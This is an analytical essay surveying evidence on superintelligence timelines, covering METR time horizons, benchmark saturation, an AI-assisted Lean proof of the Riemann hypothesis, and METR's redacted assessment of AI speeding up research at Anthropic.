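Erdil's position is the most useful to a reader who doubts the early dates, because he gives numbers and makes predictions that people can check soon. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game in Steam's large online shop, and robots will do simple physical jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. If AI does much more than that by then, his 2040 median will look too late.

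Critics quoted or summarised by Mother Jones say that AI's recent gains came with enormous increases in money and computing power, which may not continue. They add that companies usually measure those gains on simulated tests, and that the effects can be harder to find in data from real use. They also argue that AI that is good at AI research may still not produce runaway progress. People who hold these views can accept that AI will surpass humans in many fields, but they doubt that it will happen so suddenly.

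Alexander adds some possible technical obstacles. Improvement might be harder near the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from. AI might also need to keep learning on the job in a way that written notes can't replace, and there could be a worldwide shortage of computing power starting around 2028. He also assigns some probability to dates after 2045 because he might be wrong about everything.

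Yann LeCun's objection to Musk about driving concerns present systems and gives no date. Gary Marcus did take a firm position when he dismissed Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics, and this autumn's results make that dismissal look badly overconfident. But being wrong about mathematics does not show that he is wrong about machines that outperform people at everything.

Jensen Huang, who built Nvidia into the dominant maker of AI chips, said in September that Hinton's 10% figure for the risk of human extinction was "not grounded on science". His complaint is about the risk estimate, not about when superintelligence will arrive. It would also apply to Christiano's numbers, and Christiano would largely agree, since he has said they are not based on a model. But it applies as well to a confident claim that the risk is near zero.

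A reader of Patel's essay who used AI every day at work, and saw nothing like what the essay described, asked whether Patel had a real job in which he did the same. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) accepts much of this objection. Patel has argued for a year and a half that models are less useful because they can't learn as workers do, and he thinks it naive to expect today's systems to automate all office work. But his forecast depends on AI research being automated first, so the reader's experience is good evidence about offices in 2026 but weak evidence about whether AI can speed up its own development.

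In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates three beliefs that people often hold together: that AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each belief makes a claim about both the direction of change and its speed. Erdil, for example, mostly agrees with Kokotajlo about the direction but disagrees about the speed.

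### Who gains from an early date?

AI companies profit when investors and customers believe that superintelligence is close, which gives the heads of those companies a reason to exaggerate. Todd's scoring offers only slight evidence that they do. Their forecasts were a little too optimistic but still among the better ones, while the superforecasters, who sell no AI, made larger errors in the other direction.

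People who warn about AI have interests too. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in the same post where they move their forecast to 2027, and a nearer date makes their case more urgent. Their best-known work also has that year in its title. Hinton co-founded the organisation that put on Christiano's lectures. Sceptics have interests as well. Huang's fortune comes from a chip company that stricter AI rules could hurt, although excitement about superintelligence also helps it sell chips. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

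These motives are good reasons to check a claim, but they don't show whether it is true. One possible check is whether a company spends as though it believed its own forecasts. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic invests less than Amodei's optimism would suggest, but he sees an innocent explanation, since a company planning for tenfold growth every year could ruin itself by building too much too soon.

Independent examiners are another check, but they also have ties to the AI companies. Mother Jones reports that METR takes no money from the companies but depends on their cooperation for access. It also reports that Anthropic offered a job to one co-author of the Anthropic report during the project, and that the co-author declined. METR disclosed the offer and has since tightened its rules. If outsiders could see the redacted data, they could judge the report without trusting anyone's motives.

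## What do tests of AI systems show?

Naam points out that AI 2027 and many later forecasts of an early superintelligence rely on one measure, METR's time horizon.

### METR's time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR gives people a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they need. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each system's successes and failures. If *t* is the time a person needs and *P* is the chance that the system succeeds, the curve is

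*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, the value of *t* at which *P* is one half, and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) explains, and is always much shorter than the 50% horizon. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%, about the same as older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures determine the whole curve, which slopes very gently. By that curve, the model would succeed at a third of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, but it would reach 90% success only on tasks that take a person less than seven minutes.

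Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives most of the series:

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, behind the first ChatGPT | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

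The last row is only a lower bound. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find where a system fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the system fails. The larger set that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. Once a system solves most of those, a few lucky or unlucky attempts can move the estimate by many hours. For Opus 4.6, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

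Adding more long tasks helps make the estimates more precise. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 had an upper limit of over 20 hours. With the larger task set and a later correction, that limit fell to 10.4 hours, while the central estimate barely changed. But according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models had nearly saturated even the larger set by then. When Metavert checked METR's data in early October, the last update was from May, so there was no figure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

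### From 16 hours to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times 16 hours. Seven doublings multiply a quantity by 128, so a 16-hour horizon would have to double about seven times to reach a working year. The count in the table starts in March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview.

| Doubling time | Basis | Time for seven doublings | Year-long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's January estimate for models since 2024 | About 20 months | November 2027 |
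| 4 months | Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic | 28 months | July 2028 |
| 7 months | METR's original trend from 2019 to 2025 | 49 months | April 2030 |

As in Kokotajlo's forecast of automated coding, the starting value matters less than the doubling time. If the true horizon in March was 8 hours, the date moves by one doubling time, or three to seven months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% moves the date more. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was about one-eleventh of the 50% horizon, a difference of 3.4 doublings. If that ratio holds, a year-long horizon at 80% comes about 14 months later than at 50% on the middle row.

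A system that reached a year-long horizon in 2028 would succeed at half of the test tasks that take one skilled person a year. That would be economically important, but it would not show that the system greatly exceeds people, because a skilled person can do those tasks too. The time horizon also doesn't measure how long the system itself takes. A machine that did the year's work in an afternoon would have the same time horizon as one that needed a year, even though the faster machine would resemble Bostrom's speed superintelligence, at least for this kind of task.

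The tasks would also have to resemble real work. Lee notes that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. In an office, a task often depends on other people and other tasks, the goal changes along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Naam thinks this explains why AI handles much shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than the extrapolations suggest. A test that a computer can mark has to consist of fairly clear-cut tasks. He adds that METR understands the problem and is working on it.

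Timing people on year-long tasks would be very expensive. METR has elsewhere assumed a rate of $150 an hour for skilled programmers. At that rate, one 2,000-hour task would cost $300,000, and 31 would cost $9.3 million. The results would also arrive late, because if horizons doubled every four months, they would grow eightfold in the year a person spent on one task.

METR has tried another measure that does not run out of hard tasks. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the measure compares what people and AI systems must spend to achieve the same improvement. The "expenditure horizon" is the amount at which they cost the same, with AI cheaper below it and people cheaper above it.

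METR tested AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had spent roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record set in March 2026. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons, the budgets up to which they could compete with people, ranged from nothing to $3,300, and even the best models fell behind on larger budgets. METR regards its estimate of the human cost as very uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

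### An index, a set of games and a mathematics test

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score by jointly estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. A model therefore gains more from doing well on a test that most other models fail. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, o1 about 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026.

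Epoch found that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. It rose at nearly the same rate from GPT-5 to Astra, so the public index shows no clear acceleration since the one in 2024. The faster pace that METR estimated at Anthropic comes from the company's internal version of the index, which includes unreleased models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The index has the same problem with units as Bostrom's equation, so a steady 15 points a year cannot show whether the underlying ability is growing linearly, exponentially or faster.

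ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a system can cope with something new. It consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July.

On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differ because the model was tested with two different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its record of what has happened so far. The lower score comes from a standard harness that treats every company's model alike, and the higher one from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing that record. The lower score is the better measure of progress since March because it is comparable with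 the earlier scores. But people use models together with other software, so 99.9% is a fair measure of what the whole system can do. Models scored almost nothing on this test in March, and by either score it no longer shows a large gap between machines and people.

Scores on FrontierMath rose in the same way. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems with definite answers that a computer can check. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set, with 43 problems in Tier 4. Astra scored 97.6% on these in September. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

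### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Open problems have one advantage over any benchmark as a test, because no model can have seen the answer during training. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* dates the start of the run of results on such problems to May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points.

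In September OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, OpenAI's agents resolved a version in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on the same subject that day. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported that both projects used Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

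In October OpenAI released about 700 results, some of which concerned the Riemann hypothesis, posed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at inputs whose real part is exactly 1/2. The zeros other than the negative even integers determine how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from the usual estimate. One OpenAI manuscript claimed that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Norton (2026), in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, stressed that this was much weaker than the full hypothesis, and quoted a mathematician involved in the review who said it was too early to tell whether the work would help to prove it.

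Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed "maybe 2050" only 35 days earlier. Mowshowitz also relays Yudkowsky's argument for treating this result differently from the earlier ones. A sceptic could suspect that the famous problems AI had solved before just happened to suit it, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign.

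#### Who did what

Alpöge worked on the problem with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks. By his own account, he chose the direction because he wanted to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and thought they might work again.

The approach followed a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement for a simpler counterpart of the whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses functions that equal zero several times over at the same point. Detecting these repeated zeros requires differentiating the function, but whole numbers can't be differentiated. Alpöge instead used a chain of transformations, called theta lifts, in which each link imitates one of the repeated zeros. Claude proposed the length of the chain, which needs √*X* links for a sum over the primes up to *X*.

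From there, Alpöge writes, Claude "far outpaced me". He admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". The proof is evidence of what Claude can do when a specialist chooses the direction. In the summer, when someone at Anthropic simply asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis, it failed but produced a substantial partial result. Anthropic reported in August that Claude had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line, where the real part is 1/2, from 41.6% to 67.2%.

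#### What the Lean proof checks

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code rather than an ordinary paper. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks such code and accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If Claude writes a plausible step that doesn't follow, the kernel rejects it.

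A proof that passes Lean's checks could still prove something other than the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean does not check whether a formal statement expresses the hypothesis correctly. That is unlikely here. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, before there was any proof. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement.

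The other possibility is a bug in the kernel. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof after running several independent checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the checks. According to the entries listed in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a rebuild on an isolated computer reproduced the proof file byte for byte.

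Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the shortened version with several programs and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). It is no longer reasonable to treat the proof as a mere claim, and who employs its author is little reason to doubt it, since anyone can rerun the checks.

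Mathematicians have verified much more of the proof than they understand. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" and said that no human understood it yet. Rubinstein has set out the main argument in 15 steps, and others have published versions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages in ordinary mathematical language. But AI did much of the writing, and no independent person had fully reviewed these versions by the start of December, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

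### What the tests leave out

Of the things these tests leave out, reliability is the easiest to measure. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cites an OpenAI result from a test on real spreadsheets and reports, in which the newest Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, this would mean about 91% accuracy on each attempt, and a job with twenty such steps would succeed about 15% of the time. But the model may get some questions right every time and others hardly ever, which an employer could manage much more easily if someone knew which questions it tends to get wrong.

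In mathematics, a low success rate does little harm. Claude could fail at a step hundreds of times, and the proof-checking kernel would reject every failed attempt using very little computation. No similar check stops an agent from sending a wrong payment or deleting a customer's files.

These tests also barely measure learning on the job, because each task starts fresh and ends within a session. Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compares current AI to a brilliant, highly educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within a game, but a worker learns about particular clients and colleagues over months.

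METR's software tasks, FrontierMath and the ARC games involve no physical work, so a perfect score on all three would have no bearing on LeCun's complaint about driving and robots.

Nobody knows how to score some kinds of work, including writing. In August Alpöge announced a result about the six-dimensional sphere, with a paper of nearly 100 pages that he had written using Claude. Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, told Quanta that the paper was "so poorly written" that it would cause trouble for readers. Opinions about the newest models' prose differ sharply. Mowshowitz thinks AI remains remarkably bad at writing, and the journalist Kelsey Piper struggled to get good detective fiction out of several models, while the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks says Google's latest model is great at writing. Prose has no equivalent of a proof checker to settle the disagreement, which also makes it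 harder for companies to train models to write well.

### From mathematics to nearly everything

Alexandr Wang's argument for superintelligence starts with the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 began to solve the hardest AIME problems, which Wang says demand far more intellectual ability than most engineers and office workers need in their jobs. In his view, the models still lacked knowledge of particular fields, context and practical skill, and two years of progress in those areas made them strong programmers and useful general assistants.

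He expects the same to happen again on a larger scale. He writes that the Riemann hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem people have ever set themselves, and ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes him as saying that the atomic bomb was like a homework problem in comparison. This is why he thinks the remaining gaps are, as Raj quotes him, "no longer intelligence".

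This treats difficulty as a single scale, on which anyone who can do the hardest task is clever enough to do all the easier ones. In an article The Week quoted in August, three months before Wang wrote, Riemer and Peter had argued that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is very bad at others that any child can do. Because the systems talk like people, we easily assume that they have the rest of a person's abilities too. A person who proved the Riemann hypothesis could almost certainly plan a wedding, but Understanding AI suggests that a model might prove it and still struggle to plan one.

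Riemer and Peter are right about the ladder. Chess computers showed decades ago that the hardest task for people need not be the hardest for machines. But Wang also has evidence that does not depend on a ladder, since models became much better at programming and office tasks in the two years after they mastered the AIME. Epoch's index gives him some further support, because a single score can summarise many benchmarks only if models that do better on one tend to do better on the others. However, the benchmarks all have clear scores, and companies train each new model on many of these skills at once. That training could raise the scores together without producing a general ability that carries over to tasks nobody trained for.

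Yudkowsky draws a narrower conclusion, which the evidence supports better. He thinks the methods behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. His conclusion doesn't cover fields where people take years to discover whether a decision was good, or never agree about it. The proof is weak evidence for or against AI becoming very good in those fields.

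Even without a ladder, a machine could meet Bostrom's definition by overtaking people in one domain after another, each for a different reason. Riemer and Peter make a good case for testing every domain separately, but they give no reason to expect that people will stay ahead in the domains where they still lead.

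## Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI overtaking people would matter most in AI research, because an intelligence explosion has to start there. Until November 2026, nearly all the evidence about it came from the AI companies. METR then published an assessment of Anthropic based on eleven weeks of access to internal data. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

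That estimate is about the pace of progress, which is different from the speed of coding or of research. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code, and AI makes that half ten times faster. Her projects now take 55% as long, so she works about 1.8 times as fast. If she has to wait for computers to run her experiments, her results arrive at less than 1.8 times the old rate. Her company's models also improve because it trains them on more computers each year, and her faster work doesn't speed up that part of the progress.

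### Faster coding

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. This figure doesn't measure how much time Claude saved, because people still have to decide what to build and check the result, and Claude may write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

Programmers are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's best-known trial, from early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of the tasks. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, AI made them 19% slower, though afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is no guide to 2026, but programmers may well have continued to overestimate how much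 AI helps them. Reporting on a survey about AI use in May 2026, METR (2026) noted that surveys have tended to show larger gains than field experiments.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The best method of measurement became harder to use while AI tools were growing more useful. By February, METR (2026) had found that wider adoption of AI made it harder to measure productivity on single tasks.

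Most estimates for 2026 therefore rest on judgement. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post written before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, put the speed-up in research engineering at 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times a few months later. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

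### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on such surveys. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. METR said that the staff survey was too small and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it.

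In September METR returned to that possibility, testing Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten working days. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model (METR, 2026). The test was too small and short to give more than a preliminary answer, but METR was already working on a much larger assessment.

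The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of the data that Anthropic supplied, which included:

- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and what the AI agents spent on them
- the history of gains in training efficiency, and the computing power used for training
- staff numbers, and which people had contributed which advances
- the amount of code written, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys by team
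- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously

METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on topics fixed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. METR believes the two Anthropic researchers it worked with most closely knew the most about measuring the acceleration. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR could examine the models' scores much more thoroughly than the models themselves.

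### How METR arrived at 1.9

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

A reader of the report, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, put the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before. dprkay worried that the trend lines on METR's chart steered the reader, and redrew it in several ways. The size of the acceleration does depend on how one draws the line and which models one includes:

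| Comparison | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main calculation, with unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's calculation for its Claude Haiku 5.5 model, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| dprkay's version, with a one-off jump at Mythos and a steeper line after it | 1.63 |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Range across different analyses of the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |

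A one-off jump can look like a faster trend. If models normally gain 15 points a year and one unusually large model adds another 6, the year's gain is 21 points, or 1.4 times the normal amount, even though the pace hasn't permanently increased. *Over eight months of progress in two* raised this possibility about Mythos Preview, which reportedly belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus. If so, progress might slow after Mythos Preview, though perhaps to a pace still faster than the one before it.

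The main evidence that scores did more than jump once comes from unreleased models. Anthropic gave METR data on three of them, whose training finished between July and October, and their scores kept rising faster than the old trend. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could still have argued for a single step at Mythos. But dprkay suspects that two of the unreleased entries are versions of models Anthropic also released, because their dates match. If so, the chart would have fewer independent observations than points.

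The drop to 1.4 is harder to dismiss. METR raises the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. A company that started behind its competitors and then caught up would show a large acceleration in its own scores, even if the best models were improving only slightly faster. The figure is still evidence of some acceleration, but less than the headline suggests.

The index also mainly covers well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. By doing more work on gradable tasks, an AI company could double its progress on the index without doubling its progress on other tasks.

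METR also gives reasons the estimate may be too low. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's text, some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated the growth in real-world impact. METR's overall judgement was a doubling, which most but not all of the project's staff shared.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

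Training a model with more computing power usually makes it better, so more compute was the obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration. But Anthropic's training compute had already been growing for years, so it could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster. METR saw the figures and was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause.

New staff or a good run of human ideas could also explain some of the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the total pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. If the total were only 1.4 times, the same share would give about 1.3.

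METR's reasons for choosing 80% are redacted, so readers cannot judge how well they support that figure. The most direct test would compare the same researchers working with and without AI, but METR has not run one. The Decoder reports that METR thinks such an experiment would be extremely informative but hard to organise.

Staff told METR that most of the help came from AI assisting people rather than working alone, though METR also saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had therefore not reached full recursive self-improvement by the stricter definitions, but METR's findings do fit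 the looser ones, which allow people to do much of the work.

### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

If progress has doubled, the researchers must have sped up by more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) calculates the speedup this implies in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She had no part in her METR colleagues' assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

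She starts from the fact that models improve through better methods as well as through more training compute. Let *s* be the share of the old progress that came from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, total progress can double only if the methods improve faster by a factor of

1 + 1/*s*

The figure is 3 if methods supplied half of the old progress and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra's range is about 2.5 to 3, but she widens it to 2 to 3 because it is uncertain how large the acceleration is and how much of it is due to AI.

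New methods also depend on computers, since researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally, in a standard economic formula:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same experiment compute, discovering methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Keeping up that pace takes still more, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. One estimate of the total is roughly ten times the labour, which is compared to each researcher living through ten days while one day passes outside. Such a speedup is a far greater gain than having ten colleagues, because people lose time coordinating.

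Her figure is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but this agreement only weakly supports either number because the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. Before allowing for harder ideas, the required gain would be about 3 to 5 times if labour mattered twice as much as computing power, and 8 to 27 times if it mattered half as much. The calculation also takes the doubling as given. With an acceleration of 1.4 and half of the old progress coming from methods, the same formulas give a requirement of only about 3 times the labour.

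Still, Cotra's reasoning explains why AI can help researchers a lot while speeding up progress much less. By the same reasoning, a poll result of 12 doesn't show that Anthropic's models are improving 12 times as fast. She also argues that the acceleration could compound, which would require AI's help to keep growing faster than the difficulty of the research.

### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

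METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings relied on it.

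Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the question, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. Publication would, however, have let other experts try to interpret it. The public now has to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He said that he shared many of METR's conclusions, that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report within weeks with the company's own analysis of its pace.

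Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a reason to appear to be pulling ahead. It also had a reason to play down the acceleration, because speeding up its most dangerous research invites regulation. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That finding fits the second motive better than the first.

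METR's findings do not seem to be what its staff hoped for or expected. Mowshowitz says that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes wishful interpretation of the evidence less likely, though the team could still be wrong.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

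Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the July 2026 version has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from growth in computing power or other inputs.

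In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also said a speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

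In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

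The evidence is too imprecise to show whether the true number is above or below 2. METR's interval for the index runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and the result changes with the set of models used. The baseline is also debatable. METR compared recent progress with an average over a period, whereas the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI mattered much. If Anthropic had a faster stretch before then, the ratio would be lower. If AI was already helping noticeably in 2025, the proper baseline would be earlier, and perhaps slower.

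Still, the policy's wording partly supports Cotra's reading. The second condition requires only that AI be a plausible cause, so AI's own contribution need not reach a factor of 2. The policy also covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed, and the company's statement that it may cross the threshold imminently comes close to satisfying that wording. But METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks rather than the overall progress covered by the policy, and the published data don't connect the two firmly enough to conclude that the threshold has been crossed.

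### What the companies count as automated

Anthropic also measures the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so errors in the models' judgement could affect the result. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

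AI's share of the work does not translate directly into a speed-up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, if people spend much of the time they save on supervision. Even if AI did 90% of the work, the last 10% would limit the pace.

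OpenAI said in September, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached the milestone of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

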